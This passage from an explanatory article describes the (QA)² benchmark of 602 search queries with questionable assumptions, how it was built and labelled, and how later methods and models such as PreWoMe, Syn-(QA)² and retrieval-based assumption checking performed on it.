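# (QA)²: a benchmark of search questions with questionable assumptions

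## What (QA)² contains and how it was made

(QA)², short for "question answering with questionable assumptions", is a benchmark, a fixed set of 602 real search-engine queries with known labels. Half of the queries rest on an assumption that is false or that nobody can verify. "When did Marie Curie discover Uranium?" has the same defect, because the German chemist Martin Heinrich Klaproth discovered uranium, and he died fifty years before Curie was born. Anyone who replies with a year confirms the asker's mistake. An adequate answer has to deny that Curie discovered uranium, and might also name Klaproth, or the elements Curie did help to discover, polonium and radium. *Which Linguist Invented the Lightbulb?* (Kim, Pavlick and colleagues, 2021) reports that the search engine Bing returned "1896" in January 2021.

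Najoung Kim, that paper's first author, later built (QA)² with Phu Mon Htut, Samuel Bowman and Jackson Petty. They released it in December 2022 and presented it at the 2023 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL).

Linguists call this kind of background assumption a presupposition, which is something a speaker takes for granted instead of stating. Negating a sentence doesn't remove its presupposition, so "I like my sister" and "I don't like my sister" both presuppose that the speaker has a sister. Words and constructions that introduce presuppositions are called triggers. In the Curie question, the trigger is "when", since only an event that took place has a date. "The" usually presupposes that the thing it refers to exists, and a possessive such as "Ecuador's flag" presupposes that Ecuador has a flag.

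Some mistaken assumptions have no trigger. Wang and Blanco (2025), in *Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions*, give the example "How can we see the moon in the middle of the day?" Turning this question into a statement gives a true one, because the moon is often visible by day, but the asker apparently believes that it should appear only at night. The broader term "questionable assumption" covers anything a question takes for granted that is false or unverifiable. A question labelled as resting on at least one such assumption is called a false-assumption question. Valid-assumption questions have a straight answer because all their assumptions hold.

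An assumption is false if the facts contradict it. It is unverifiable if the evidence consulted cannot confirm it, though a better source might. For example, an encyclopedia article on *Back to the Future* that mentions no fourth film does not show that there will never be one. Kim and colleagues' system consulted only one Wikipedia article per question, so they had it reply that it "could not verify" an assumption rather than that the assumption was false.

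### The 2021 forerunner

That system was developed in response to a problem with Natural Questions, a large Google dataset that pairs search queries with Wikipedia articles. About half of its questions have no answer in the paired article, and systems of the time marked them "unanswerable" without giving a reason. Two authors read 100 random unanswerable questions that began with words such as "who" or "where". They agreed that an unverifiable presupposition explained the failure in 30 of them. One was "what is the stock symbol for mars candy"; Mars is not publicly traded, so it has no stock symbol. Questions of this grammatical type make up about 69% of the dataset's development portion, so the estimate for all unanswerable questions is roughly 21%. This assumes that no other type of question fails for this reason, so the true share may be higher.

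Half the dataset is unanswerable, so 21% of that half is about a tenth of all its queries. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) counted only presuppositions that are false as a matter of general knowledge, and put their share in Natural Questions below 5%. The first figure also includes presuppositions that can't be verified from the given article, which probably explains much of the difference.

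Kim and colleagues then tested whether people want an explanation when a question's presupposition fails. Five raters compared four kinds of reply to 100 questions, two replies at a time. For "where can i buy a japanese dwarf flying squirrel", one reply stated only that the question was unanswerable. The second also explained that the system could not verify that anyone sells the animal. The third gave a random sentence from a related article as its "reason", to control for raters liking longer replies, and the fourth came from a system that searched all of Wikipedia. Raters preferred the explanation of the failed presupposition to each of the other replies, and clearly preferred it to the bare "unanswerable". The result supports giving such explanations, but there were only five raters, and people wrote the preferred explanations by hand, so it remains open whether a machine can produce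 them.

The proposed machine worked in three steps:

1. It generated presuppositions from the question by applying templates to its grammatical structure. "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" became "some linguist invented the lightbulb".
2. It verified each presupposition against the Wikipedia article.
3. It put any presupposition that failed into a stock sentence explaining why the question had no answer.

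The first step went fairly well, with 83% of the 162 generated presuppositions being real presuppositions of their questions. The failures included the claim that a bachelor has a degree, drawn from "Bachelor's degree". Verification was less successful. The best model tested reached 79% accuracy, while always giving the more common verdict would have scored 78%. On a measure that gives the rarer verdict equal weight, the model scored 0.60 against 0.44 for that strategy, but it was still far from reliable. Giving the presuppositions and verdicts to a full question-answering model raised its main score only from 0.645 to 0.649.

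### Queries, labels and splits

(QA)² addresses the same concern with a test that can be run on any system. Its questions came from Google's autocomplete service, according to *I Could've Asked That* (2024), a study of how to reformulate unanswerable questions. The builders entered eight question words (when, where, which, how, what, why, who and whose) and collected the completions. Autocomplete suggests what many people have typed, so the questions are popular and keep their askers' untidy wording. One example is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton". The ship sailed from Southampton but was built at a Belfast yard.

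Crowdworkers, who are paid per task online, then searched for relevant documents and checked whether each question's assumptions held. Wang and Blanco report that the workers also wrote answers. They apparently did not do so for every question, since Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found no reference answers for the questions with valid assumptions. The supporting evidence consists of links to web pages, so researchers who want the text have to fetch it, as Wang, Shwartz and Gonen did.

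According to *PreWoMe* (Han, Park and Lee, 2023), the 602 questions are divided into 32 for adaptation and 570 for evaluation, and half the questions in each part have false assumptions while the other half have valid ones. The even split is a design choice and doesn't reflect how often people ask questions with false assumptions. Wang and colleagues put that share at about 13% in a small sample of real chatbot queries.

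(QA)² has no training set. Its 32 adaptation questions are for few-shot prompting, in which a model is given a few worked examples before the question it has to answer. Fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, takes more examples. In *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) used 256 false-premise questions to bring models of over a billion parameters above 70% accuracy on their own dataset, FalseQA. Crowdworkers would have had to research each question on the open web to collect that many for (QA)², along with as many valid ones. Setting aside several hundred of the existing 602 questions would have left few to test on.

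Without a training set from (QA)², Wang and Blanco trained a smaller language model on other datasets. Its best result on (QA)² was 56%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing on a balanced test. However, a model that has never trained on these questions cannot have learned their annotators' habits, so a good score is more likely to reflect knowledge of the world.

### CREPE and FalseQA

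Two other datasets appeared at about the same time, and later studies often use all three together, but the three differ in ways that affect what a score means.

| | (QA)² | CREPE | FalseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of questions | Popular Google queries | Reddit forum posts | Written to order |
| Labelled questions | 602 | 8,466 | 4,730 |
| Share with false assumptions | 50% | About 25% | 50% |
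| Training questions | None (32 for prompting) | 3,462 | 2,374 |
| Basis of the label | Crowdworkers' web research | Top-voted reply to the post | The question writer's intention |

CREPE's questions come from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Many concern science, and the mistake is often buried in a chain of reasoning. One asker wonders how anything can move if every action has an equal and opposite reaction, assuming that both forces act on the same object. Yu and colleagues kept roughly the natural proportion of faulty questions, which make up 25% of the test set and 26% of the whole dataset. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, because a program that called every test question valid would be right 75% of the time. They used macro-F1 instead, which scores the two classes separately and averages the results. The same program would score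 42.9 out of 100 on this measure. Accuracy is adequate for (QA)², where giving the same answer to every question scores exactly 50%.

FalseQA has a different purpose. Twenty annotators invented questions such as "When did China become a member of the EU?" and then changed each one as little as possible to make it valid. The resulting 2,365 pairs contain equal numbers of valid and invalid questions. Hu and colleagues decided against natural questions partly because false premises are rare in ordinary text, and partly because they wanted mistakes that were obvious to people, whereas a premise that fooled its asker is hard for others to spot. Models that compared the size of tigers' eggs and hens' eggs mostly answered correctly when asked directly whether tigers lay eggs, which suggested to the team that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it.

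When a model misses a false assumption in one of the real queries in (QA)², it may lack the relevant fact, or it may have the fact and fail to apply it. The invented questions in FalseQA, however, can be worded unnaturally. Wang and Blanco cite "What is the length of the arm?", edited from a question about the length of the air, and suspect that such wording explains why their method so often rejected valid questions there. Real queries are better for judging how a system would handle the public's questions, though (QA)² has only 602 of them.

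### Proving a negative

Real queries are also harder to label, because writers rarely record what did not happen, a tendency researchers call reporting bias. A biography of Curie has no reason to mention that she did not discover uranium, but an annotator can still reject that assumption because Klaproth discovered it before her. Often there is no such contradicting fact. For the query "who played david brent's girlfriend in the office", from Natural Questions, the annotator has to read about the programme, find no mention of a girlfriend, and infer that there was none. That inference is more reliable from a full plot summary, which would probably mention a main character's girlfriend, than from a short cast list.

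People disagree even when they judge the same evidence. In the 2021 study, two of the researchers judged whether a given Wikipedia page supported each of 462 presuppositions, and their agreement was 0.658 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Yu and colleagues spared annotators the search for evidence by letting them rely on the top-voted Reddit reply, in which someone has usually already explained the mistake. Two people scored 85.1 in macro-F1 when they saw the reply and 70.9 when they searched the web themselves instead. Of 44 errors made without the reply, about a third came from ambiguity in the question, over a fifth from conflicting information on the web, and only 11% from failing to find evidence.

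Annotators for (QA)² had no such reply to work from, so some of its labels are probably open to dispute. However, when Wang and Blanco examined 100 of their best method's errors on each of the three datasets, they listed wrong labels as a common cause for CREPE and FalseQA but not for (QA)². For (QA)², they pointed to ambiguous questions and gaps in specialised knowledge, such as the plots of television series.

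One of their examples of the latter is "What episode does Aiden come back in Just Like That?" The character returned to the series in 2023, after the release of (QA)². An assumption that was false when an annotator checked it can become true later, and a current model may then lose a point for a correct answer.

A yes-or-no label also doesn't show which assumption failed. One false-assumption question in the tests by Han and colleagues asks who won Muhammad Ali's fight against Michael Dokes. According to the reference answer, the two boxed an exhibition in 1977 that ended without a decision, so there was a fight but no winner. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, replied that they had never fought. This counts as a success if the model is judged only on whether it detects a false assumption.

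### How precise a score can be

(QA)² is small, so accuracy measured on it is imprecise even if every label is right. If its questions are a random sample of the queries that matter, the 95% margin of error on an accuracy p measured over n questions is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Wang and Blanco's best results are near 76%. With p = 0.76 and n = 570, the margin is 3.5 percentage points, which puts the underlying accuracy between 72.5% and 79.5%. The best earlier score they list, 64%, is well outside that range. But four of their own variants score between 76.2% and 76.5%, a difference of fewer than two questions, which is too small to rank them.

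Comparisons between systems can be somewhat more precise than the margin implies, because both systems answer the same questions. Wang and Blanco use McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

Scores on one half of the benchmark are less precise. A score of 75% on the 285 false-assumption questions has a margin of error of 5 points, so a system with that score and one that scores 72% may well be equally good. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. On CREPE's test portion, which has 3,004 questions, the margin at 76% accuracy would be 1.5 points.

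## The first tests, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

(QA)² gave language models three tasks. In detection, a model answers yes or no when asked whether a question contains a false assumption. In verification, it checks the question's assumptions as a separate step. In the third task, it writes a full answer, which human raters judge as acceptable or not. Later papers report the overall conclusions of this evaluation but no scores for individual versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI model family of the time.

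Models did poorly both at detecting questionable assumptions and at giving full answers, according to *Syn-QA2* (Daswani, Sawant and Kim, 2024). Wang and Blanco report a best detection accuracy of 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. With 570 questions, the margin of error is about 4 points, so the best system did better than guessing, but it still misjudged over a third of the questions.

Detection takes much less work to score than acceptability, because a program can compare each yes or no with the label, whereas a person has to read every full answer. According to Daswani and colleagues, the original work showed that the two scores correlate well, which made detection a convenient substitute. However, the correlation shows only that systems with better detection also tend to give better answers, and a system can still be far better at one task than the other.

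The (QA)² paper also tested task decomposition, in which a model checks a question's assumptions before answering it. The benefit was limited, even though a model that has just concluded that Curie did not discover uranium should be less likely to supply a date for the discovery. Other researchers soon divided the work differently.

### PreWoMe

Han and colleagues called their 2023 version PreWoMe, for "presupposition as working memory". It uses only three prompts, each with six worked examples, and needs no training. Han and colleagues illustrate the steps with the question "Who is the only Indian to win the Oscar for music?"

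1. The model extracts the presuppositions. Here it listed two: that the Oscars have a category for music, and that only one Indian has won it. The researchers' program then added a third, which it attaches to every question: that there is a single clear answer.
2. The model writes feedback and an action. The feedback is a verdict on the presuppositions, in this case that the second is false. The action is an instruction for the final answer, in this case to correct that mistake and respond accordingly.
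3. The model receives the question again, along with the feedback and the action, and writes the answer.

The added presupposition is meant to catch ambiguous questions. "Who won the war between Ethiopia and Italy?" has no single answer, because the two countries fought two wars with different winners. The action for that question was to name the winner of each war.

Han and colleagues tested PreWoMe on the 285 false-assumption questions in the evaluation part of (QA)². They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored 22.77 when it answered directly and 28.30 with PreWoMe. With the decomposition prompt from the original (QA)² work it scored 24.7, hardly more than the 24.57 it scored with a general prompt to reason in steps. Both intermediate steps of PreWoMe seem necessary, because removing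 either one eliminated almost all of the gain. The score fell to 22.89 without the presuppositions and to 23.27 without the feedback and action.

GPT-4 was very good at the first step, extracting presuppositions. Of the 395 it extracted from 150 questions, 391 (99%) really were assumptions of the question, compared with 83% for the grammatical templates of 2021. It was less good at judging them. In its feedback, GPT-4 reported a false presupposition for 74.4% of the false-assumption questions, called another 14.0% ambiguous, and treated the remaining 11.6% as normal. PreWoMe raised the score from 22.38 to 30.45 when the feedback was right, but lowered it from 24.02 to 21.93, below GPT-4's score without help, when the feedback was wrong.

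An experiment with the weaker GPT-3.5 also suggests that the verdict matters most. GPT-3.5's score rose from 22.49 to 24.80 with its own feedback and actions, and to 26.56 with GPT-4's, which was higher than GPT-4's own score when it answered directly.

The 74.4% is not comparable with the earlier 64%, because it covers only questions with a false assumption. A model that objected to everything would score 100% on these. Han and colleagues also tested 497 normal questions from a biomedical dataset, and the feedback wrongly reported a false presupposition in 6.6% of them. But biomedical experts had worded those questions more carefully than people word their searches.

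### What word overlap measures

*ROUGE* (2004) introduced the ROUGE measures for grading machine-written summaries against human ones. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. If this sequence has k words, the model's answer has n words and the reference answer has m, then precision is P = k/n, recall is R = k/m, and the score is 100 × 2PR/(P + R).

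If the reference answer to the Curie question is "Marie Curie did not discover uranium", the reply "Marie Curie did discover uranium" scores 91. All five of its words appear in the reference in the same order, so precision is 1 and recall is 5/6. "No, that was Martin Klaproth" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. ROUGE-L gives "not" the same weight as any other word, even though it determines whether the answer corrects the mistake.

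Real answers are longer than this, but they have the same problem. In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) examined paragraph-length answers to questions from the "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. They found that repeating the question several times, or returning the answer to a random other question, could beat a real question-answering system on ROUGE-L. Their own system scored higher than answers written by people, yet volunteers who compared the two preferred the human answer about 70% of the time and the system's about 15%.

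Wang and Blanco make a related objection to BLEU, another overlap measure. An answer can be true and still leave a false assumption uncorrected. In one example, someone who thinks the 2020 Olympics took place in 2020 asked about them, and ChatGPT replied that the United States won the most gold medals. The reply is correct but doesn't tell the asker that the Games took place in 2021. Comparing an answer's wording with a single reference answer can't reliably separate such replies from those that correct the mistake.

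The rise from 22.77 to 28.30 is therefore weak evidence that PreWoMe corrected more assumptions. A human evaluation provides better evidence. Han and colleagues drew 90 questions from three datasets, including (QA)², and had three evaluators choose between PreWoMe's answer and GPT-4's direct answer. The majority favoured PreWoMe overall, and on (QA)² it had a notable lead in correctness, although the sample was small.

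Wang and colleagues also got better answers in 2026 when they applied PreWoMe to (QA)² with a much newer Google model, Gemini 3 Flash. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only if the answer clearly rejected the false assumption and explained why. With web search available, 90% of PreWoMe's answers to false-assumption questions received a 5, against 82% of direct answers. The method therefore seems to help with false assumptions, though the newer model's direct answers needed improvement far less often.

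### Syn-(QA)²

Popular search queries tend to concern people and events that many web pages describe, so the relevant facts are probably in a model's training data. Daswani and colleagues, including Najoung Kim, who led the work on (QA)², wanted to test models on the "long tail", the many questions that hardly anyone asks. They generated 1,812 pairs of questions, called Syn-(QA)² for "synthetic". The questions in each pair differ in a single name, and only one has a false assumption. Phrasing and style therefore cannot explain a difference in a model's results, whereas they could with the unrelated queries in (QA)².

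Of these pairs, 1,165 are "single-hop", meaning that one fact is enough to answer the valid question. The researchers made them from Wikidata, a public database that records relations between things:

1. They chose 21 relations, such as "relative of", and sampled 200 pairs of names for each. One true record links Imran Khan and Aamir Khan.
2. They replaced one name with a similar one, judging similarity by shared attributes such as occupation and place of birth. Imran Khan became Ranbir Kapoor.
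3. They put both versions into a template, which gave "What is the familial connection between Ranbir Kapoor and Aamir Khan?" and its valid twin.
4. They read through the 1,953 resulting candidates and removed those in which the swap had not produced a false assumption.

The other 647 pairs are "multi-hop", which means they require the model to combine facts. They come from HotpotQA, a dataset that supplies each question with relevant articles and some irrelevant ones as distractors. The researchers replaced the title of a relevant article with the title of the most similar distractor, measuring similarity by the number of Wikipedia categories the two articles shared. Roger O. Egeberg and Steven K. Galson, for example, are both listed as American public health doctors. A manual check reduced 893 candidates to 647.

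Daswani and colleagues tested five models that are now several generations old. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had the best detection accuracy on single-hop questions, at 62%, and GPT-4 had the best on multi-hop questions, at 67%. Neither model was good at both, and GPT-3.5 scored only 46% on the multi-hop set. Adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its accuracy to 77% and 76% on a sample of 120 pairs from each set, but the test cost about $100.

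Asking the models to explain their reasoning brought no substantial benefit. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) later tested models trained to reason at length on a different set of queries, which covered health, science and general knowledge. These models did 2–11% better than other models but still failed to challenge 26–42% of false presuppositions.

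Several of the older models gave nearly the same answer to every question. Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, called nearly everything false, and Google's Flan-T5 almost always answered "no". Their accuracy of close to 50% therefore can't be used to judge what they know.

Daswani and colleagues also tested how well GPT-4 and Llama 2 detected questionable assumptions in (QA)² itself. Two of the researchers then judged whether full answers to 100 single-hop and 100 multi-hop questions were acceptable. Half of the questions had false assumptions.

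| | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, (QA)² | 74% | 49% |
| Detection, single-hop | 60% | 50% |
| Acceptability, single-hop | 89% | 79% |
| Detection, multi-hop | 67% | 50% |
| Acceptability, multi-hop | 66% | 52% |

GPT-4 did better on the natural questions than on either synthetic set, which supports the view that obscure facts make false assumptions harder to detect. Llama 2 showed the same bias on all three sets, so its results neither support nor weaken that view.

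More surprisingly, both models answered single-hop questions far better than they detected the false assumptions in them. Llama 2 gave 79 acceptable answers, of which at most 50 were to valid questions, so it also answered at least 29 of the 50 false-assumption questions acceptably. By the same arithmetic, it answered at least 29 valid questions acceptably, although in the detection task it would have called the assumptions in most of these false. On multi-hop questions the gap disappears. GPT-4 answered these much worse than single-hop questions but scored slightly better on them in detection, so detection scores alone would give the wrong idea of which it found harder.

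### A question inside a question

Daswani and colleagues suggest that the detection task is difficult because of its wording. It puts one question inside another, as in asking whether "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" rests on a mistake. Such sentences are probably much rarer in training data than ordinary requests for information, so a model may have had little training on them. As evidence, the researchers report that Flan-T5 answered "no" even when they quoted a question and asked whether it was a question.

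If they are right, this would explain why task decomposition helped so little. Decomposition relies on the steps being easier than the whole task, but here the first step may be harder. On single-hop questions, GPT-4 gave acceptable answers 89% of the time but correctly detected whether the question contained a questionable assumption only 60% of the time. If GPT-4 had to follow its own detection verdicts, it would be misled on about 40% of these questions, including many it would otherwise have answered well. In PreWoMe's results, wrong feedback likewise left GPT-4 worse off than no feedback.

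The hypothesis can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 scored 74% on (QA)² and 60% on the single-hop set in the same task, so knowledge of the subject must matter as well. Flan-T5's failure is also weak evidence about GPT-4, a much more capable model. Wang and Blanco later tested the hypothesis almost directly by rewriting the questions in (QA)² as statements, which removes the inner question. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, scored 71% on the statements and 72% on the original questions. The rewriting should have helped if the inner question had been the main obstacle, but Wang and Blanco think it also removed clues to what the asker believed, which could have offset any benefit.

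Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that models are poor at checking facts. They took the assumptions behind 300 pairs of single-hop questions from Syn-(QA)², wrote them as plain statements, and asked models whether each was true. A small version of Llama 3 rejected 96% of the false statements but accepted only 23% of the true ones. This resembles Llama 2's tendency to call everything false, though these prompts contained no inner question that the model could misread.

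Without outside evidence, even Gemini 3 Flash accepted only 74% of the true statements. Such errors accumulate when a system splits a question into several assumptions and requires all of them to pass. If a valid question has three true assumptions, and each independently has a 74% chance of passing, the system accepts the question only about 41% of the time.

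## Finding false assumptions with retrieved evidence

A model that misjudges facts from memory may do better if it can look them up. Wang and Blanco tested this in 2025 by giving models sentences from Wikipedia along with each question. They compared three ways of deciding whether a question contains a false assumption:

1. **Fact-checking.** GPT-4 rewrites the question as a statement, and a specialised model judges whether the evidence supports it.
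2. **Direct prompting.** A general-purpose model reads the question, or the statement, after four worked examples. It then answers yes or no when asked whether the text contains false assumptions. The prompt may include evidence.
3. **Atomic assumptions.** GPT-4o lists the elementary statements that the asker takes to be true, and a model checks them one by one, with or without evidence.

The question "When did the San Andreas Fault last erupt?" becomes "The San Andreas Fault has erupted before" when rewritten as a statement. The third method instead produced three assumptions, which were that the fault is a geological feature, that it can erupt, and that it has erupted at a known time. The first is true. The other two are false because most volcanic activity happens where the Earth's rigid outer layer is being destroyed, and none of that layer is lost at a transform fault like the San Andreas.

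One false assumption is enough to mark a question as false. If Lᵢ is 1 when assumption i is true and 0 when it is false, the verdict is L = L₁ ∧ L₂ ∧ … ∧ Lₙ. For the San Andreas question, this gives 1 ∧ 0 ∧ 0 = 0. The list also shows the asker which assumptions are false.

### What evidence adds

To find evidence for (QA)², Wang and Blanco searched Google for each question, restricted the results to Wikipedia and kept the top three articles. A second model ranked the sentences in these articles by how close their meaning was to the question, and the ten closest went into the prompt. For comparison, the researchers also ran the tests with "gold" evidence, which is supporting text from the dataset's human annotators.

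The table gives accuracy on (QA)², in per cent. GPT-4o wrote all the atomic assumptions.

| Model and input | No evidence | Retrieved evidence | Gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question | 72.32 | 76.46 | 85.96 |
| GPT-4o, statement | 71.05 | 76.51 | 84.74 |
| GPT-4o, atomic assumptions | 71.39 | 73.86 | 83.81 |
| Fact-checker, statement | – | 73.33 | 75.71 |
| Llama 3 70B, question | 55.37 | 63.33 | 80.53 |
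| Llama 3 70B, atomic assumptions | 60.53 | 65.79 | 78.95 |
| Mistral 7B, question | 50.72 | 52.46 | 72.40 |
| Mistral 7B, atomic assumptions | 57.02 | 60.70 | 64.74 |

GPT-4o alone beat the earlier best of 64%, and retrieved evidence added four points, a statistically significant gain. But with only the closest sentence as evidence, GPT-4o scored about 70%, slightly worse than with none. Five sentences brought it back to 72%, and ten raised it to 76%. Wang and Blanco tried no more than ten, so more might have helped further.

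By contrast, accuracy fell from 72.32% to 67.03% when the researchers asked GPT-4o to write some relevant knowledge itself and then added that text to the prompt. They suspect that models tend to repeat claims in a prompt even when those claims are wrong. If so, a model that partly accepts a false assumption could write a passage supporting it and then treat that passage as a source.

OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 75.08% without evidence. This is too close to GPT-4o's 76.46% with evidence to show which approach is more accurate. Reasoning added 568 tokens (word fragments) per question, compared with 304 for the evidence, and running o1 cost about five times as much as running GPT-4o.

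Search was a major weakness of these systems. Gold evidence raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 13.6 points, while retrieved evidence raised it by only 4.1. Replacing the retrieved sentences with gold evidence would have removed about 40% of GPT-4o's remaining errors. Llama 3 70B, which was far behind GPT-4o without evidence, did better with gold evidence than GPT-4o did with retrieved evidence.

The gap probably overstates what a better search engine could achieve. The annotators had researched each question before choosing sources, so they knew which assumption was doubtful. They could also use the whole web, whereas the search covered only Wikipedia. Wang and Blanco call the gold scores an unrealistic upper bound. Even with gold evidence, GPT-4o misjudged 14% of the questions, so some errors must come from how it used the evidence or from incorrect labels.

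Yu and colleagues had found a similar weakness in an older system on CREPE in 2022. They traced 86% of the false presuppositions it missed to retrieval. The passages were on the wrong topic in 42% of the misses, on the right topic but unrelated to the false presupposition in 32%, and related to it but not direct enough in 12%. A search based on similarity to the question easily finds pages about the San Andreas Fault, but the sentence that shows whether the assumption is true may be in an article about volcanoes.

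### Is this just fact-checking?

Wang and Blanco conclude that detecting false assumptions can't be reduced to fact verification, the task of deciding whether a source supports a claim. They base this on questions that become true statements when rephrased, like the one about the moon by day. Another is "Why can bald people still grow beards?" The asker seems to think that head hair and facial hair are the same, but a fact-checker should accept the statement "Bald people can still grow beards".

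These examples show that a fact-checker will miss some false assumptions, but not how many. To find out, Wang and Blanco used a seven-billion-parameter version of the fact-checker introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). It estimates the probability that a text supports a claim, and they counted any claim that scored below 0.5 as false. They report that simple prompts and small trained models outperform it even when it has gold evidence.

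On (QA)², the fact-checker scored 73.33% with retrieved evidence, slightly above GPT-4o alone, and 75.71% with gold evidence. The small trained model scored only 56%. On CREPE, the fact-checker did worse than GPT-4o alone. Its macro-F1 was 54.36 even with gold evidence, while GPT-4o scored 62.62 without any evidence. The fact-checker also trailed on FalseQA, but only by about three points.

The models in these comparisons differ greatly in ability, so part of the difference in scores may have nothing to do with the task. A fairer test gives GPT-4o the same evidence with either the question or its rewriting as a statement. With gold evidence, using the statement lowered the score by 1.2 points on (QA)² and 3.4 on CREPE. With retrieved evidence, it did not lower the score on (QA)² but lowered it by about 5 points on CREPE.

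The kinds of mistake in CREPE help explain this. When Yu and colleagues sorted 50 of its false presuppositions, 22% concerned a supposed relationship between facts, often causal, and another 22% a supposed property of something. They describe both kinds as often very implicit. Search queries are shorter, and their mistakes tend to be more explicit. For example, a fact-checker with the right page can reject the statement that the San Andreas Fault has erupted.

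The third method also narrows the disagreement to how a model works out what the asker believes, which does not reduce to fact-checking. Once the model has written down a false statement such as "Head hair is the same as facial hair", checking it is ordinary fact verification.

### Checking assumptions one by one

Wang and Blanco state that atomic assumptions gave the best results so far on all three datasets. Their scores support this by small margins on CREPE and FalseQA, but not on (QA)², where GPT-4o scored 73.86% with atomic assumptions and retrieved evidence and 76.46% with just the question and the same evidence. The difference is about 15 questions out of 570. The published significance tests compare results with and without evidence but do not compare methods, so it is safer to conclude that the extra steps did not help GPT-4o than that they harmed it.

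Atomic assumptions did help the weaker models. With retrieved evidence, assumptions written by GPT-4o raised Llama 3 70B's score from 63.33% to 65.79%, and that of Mistral 7B, a much smaller open model, from 52.46% to 60.70%. When each model wrote its own assumptions, Llama still scored 66.97%, but Mistral fell back to 52.61%, so Mistral's gain seems to have come from GPT-4o's assumptions.

In a manual check of the assumptions that models wrote for 200 (QA)² questions, 98% of GPT-4o's assumptions were correct readings of the question, compared with 90% of Llama's and 82% of Mistral's. The check could not measure how many assumptions the models missed, because there is no complete list to compare with. If a model misses a question's only false assumption, the question is judged to have no false assumptions.

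Errors also accumulate over a list of assumptions, even if the checker accepts far more than 74% of true statements. Across the three datasets, GPT-4o wrote an average of 4.7 assumptions per question. If the checker accepts each true assumption with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a valid question passes with probability 0.95^4.7 ≈ 0.79, so about one valid question in five is rejected. For (QA)² alone, the average was 4.2 assumptions, which gives 0.81.

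The same errors can raise the system's score on false-assumption questions. Suppose a question has one false and four true assumptions, and the checker catches the false one half the time and wrongly rejects each true one 5% of the time. The system marks the question as false 59% of the time (1 − 0.5 × 0.95⁴) rather than 50%, because it sometimes misses the false assumption but rejects a true one. Its verdict is then scored as correct, even though it tells the asker that something true is false.

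It is uncertain how often the checker accepts true assumptions in valid questions. Two graduate students labelled the assumptions behind a sample of false-assumption questions from each dataset, and on (QA)² the checker had accepted 81% of the true ones. If that rate applied to valid questions and the errors were independent, only about 41% of valid questions would pass, and overall accuracy could not exceed 71%. The method scored 73.86%, so at least one of these conditions must be wrong. Errors probably cluster, since the assumptions behind a question overlap. True assumptions may also be harder to recognise when they come from a question that makes a false one. For example, "Pencils no longer contain lead" is true but comes from a question that wrongly assumes they once did. Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that over-rejection persists in newer systems.

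Research on fact-checking suggests another reason why splitting the question didn't help GPT-4o. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) divided 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 simpler claims, and annotators marked the evidence relevant to each. Splitting a rumour clearly helped only when each claim was paired with its own evidence. Repeating the whole rumour's evidence after every claim didn't help and often made the results worse.

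Wang and Blanco's system resembles the less successful arrangement, because it searched for evidence once, using the question or the statement, rather than separately for each assumption. This may be why retrieved evidence added only 2.5 points to GPT-4o's score with atomic assumptions, compared with 4.1 when GPT-4o read the question directly. Akhter and colleagues also found that a checker harms the final verdict less when it abstains on doubtful parts than when it is confidently wrong about them. Wang and Blanco's rule doesn't allow abstaining, since every assumption must be either true or false.

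GPT-4o's result is not unusual. *MiniCheck* reports almost no change in GPT-4's performance when claims were split into two to four facts that all had to be supported. Splitting made checking two to four times as expensive, and the paper advises against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

The stronger case for atomic assumptions on (QA)², then, is that they explain the verdict. Models don't always explain a false assumption correctly, even when they are told there is one. Wang and Blanco told GPT-4o that each of 100 (QA)² questions contained a false assumption and asked it to say what was wrong. It succeeded for 86% of them. For "When did horses stop being used for glue?", GPT-4o incorrectly answered that horses had never been used for glue, when they still are.

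In its own test on (QA)², the atomic method had an F1 score of 0.86 for judging individual assumptions. A question has several assumptions, so the share of questions with every assumption judged correctly is probably lower. The two results therefore don't show which method explains mistakes better.

### The remaining errors

Wang and Blanco analysed the errors of what they call their best approach, in which GPT-4o read the question with retrieved evidence but without atomic assumptions. On (QA)², 52.5% of its errors were false alarms, in which it objected to a valid question, and 47.5% were misses. At 76.21% accuracy, this is roughly 71 false alarms and 64 misses among 285 questions of each kind. GPT-4o therefore had no strong bias towards either answer, but it would have wrongly challenged about one valid question in four.

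The search had returned irrelevant evidence in 24% of the 300 errors the researchers examined, 100 from each dataset. For "How to open the door in the house?", for example, it found a sentence about open houses, where landlords show a property. The 24% figure is well below the 40% of errors that gold evidence would have removed on (QA)², perhaps because many retrieved sentences were on the right topic but didn't address the doubtful assumption.

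Ambiguous questions caused another 4–5% of errors. For example, "When did the Beatles get married?" has several correct answers because the members married at different times, and it is debatable whether the question contains a false assumption. Missing specialised knowledge caused errors only on (QA)², where Wang and Blanco give its share as 10%. However, their categories add up to 100% across all three datasets combined, which suggests that the 10% is a share of the total errors. If so, specialised knowledge would account for about 30% of the errors on (QA)².

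Half of the false alarms and 35% of the misses fitted none of the categories. One of these was "When does Korea get a new president?", whose answer changes with every election.

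## Abstention scores and the effect on ordinary questions

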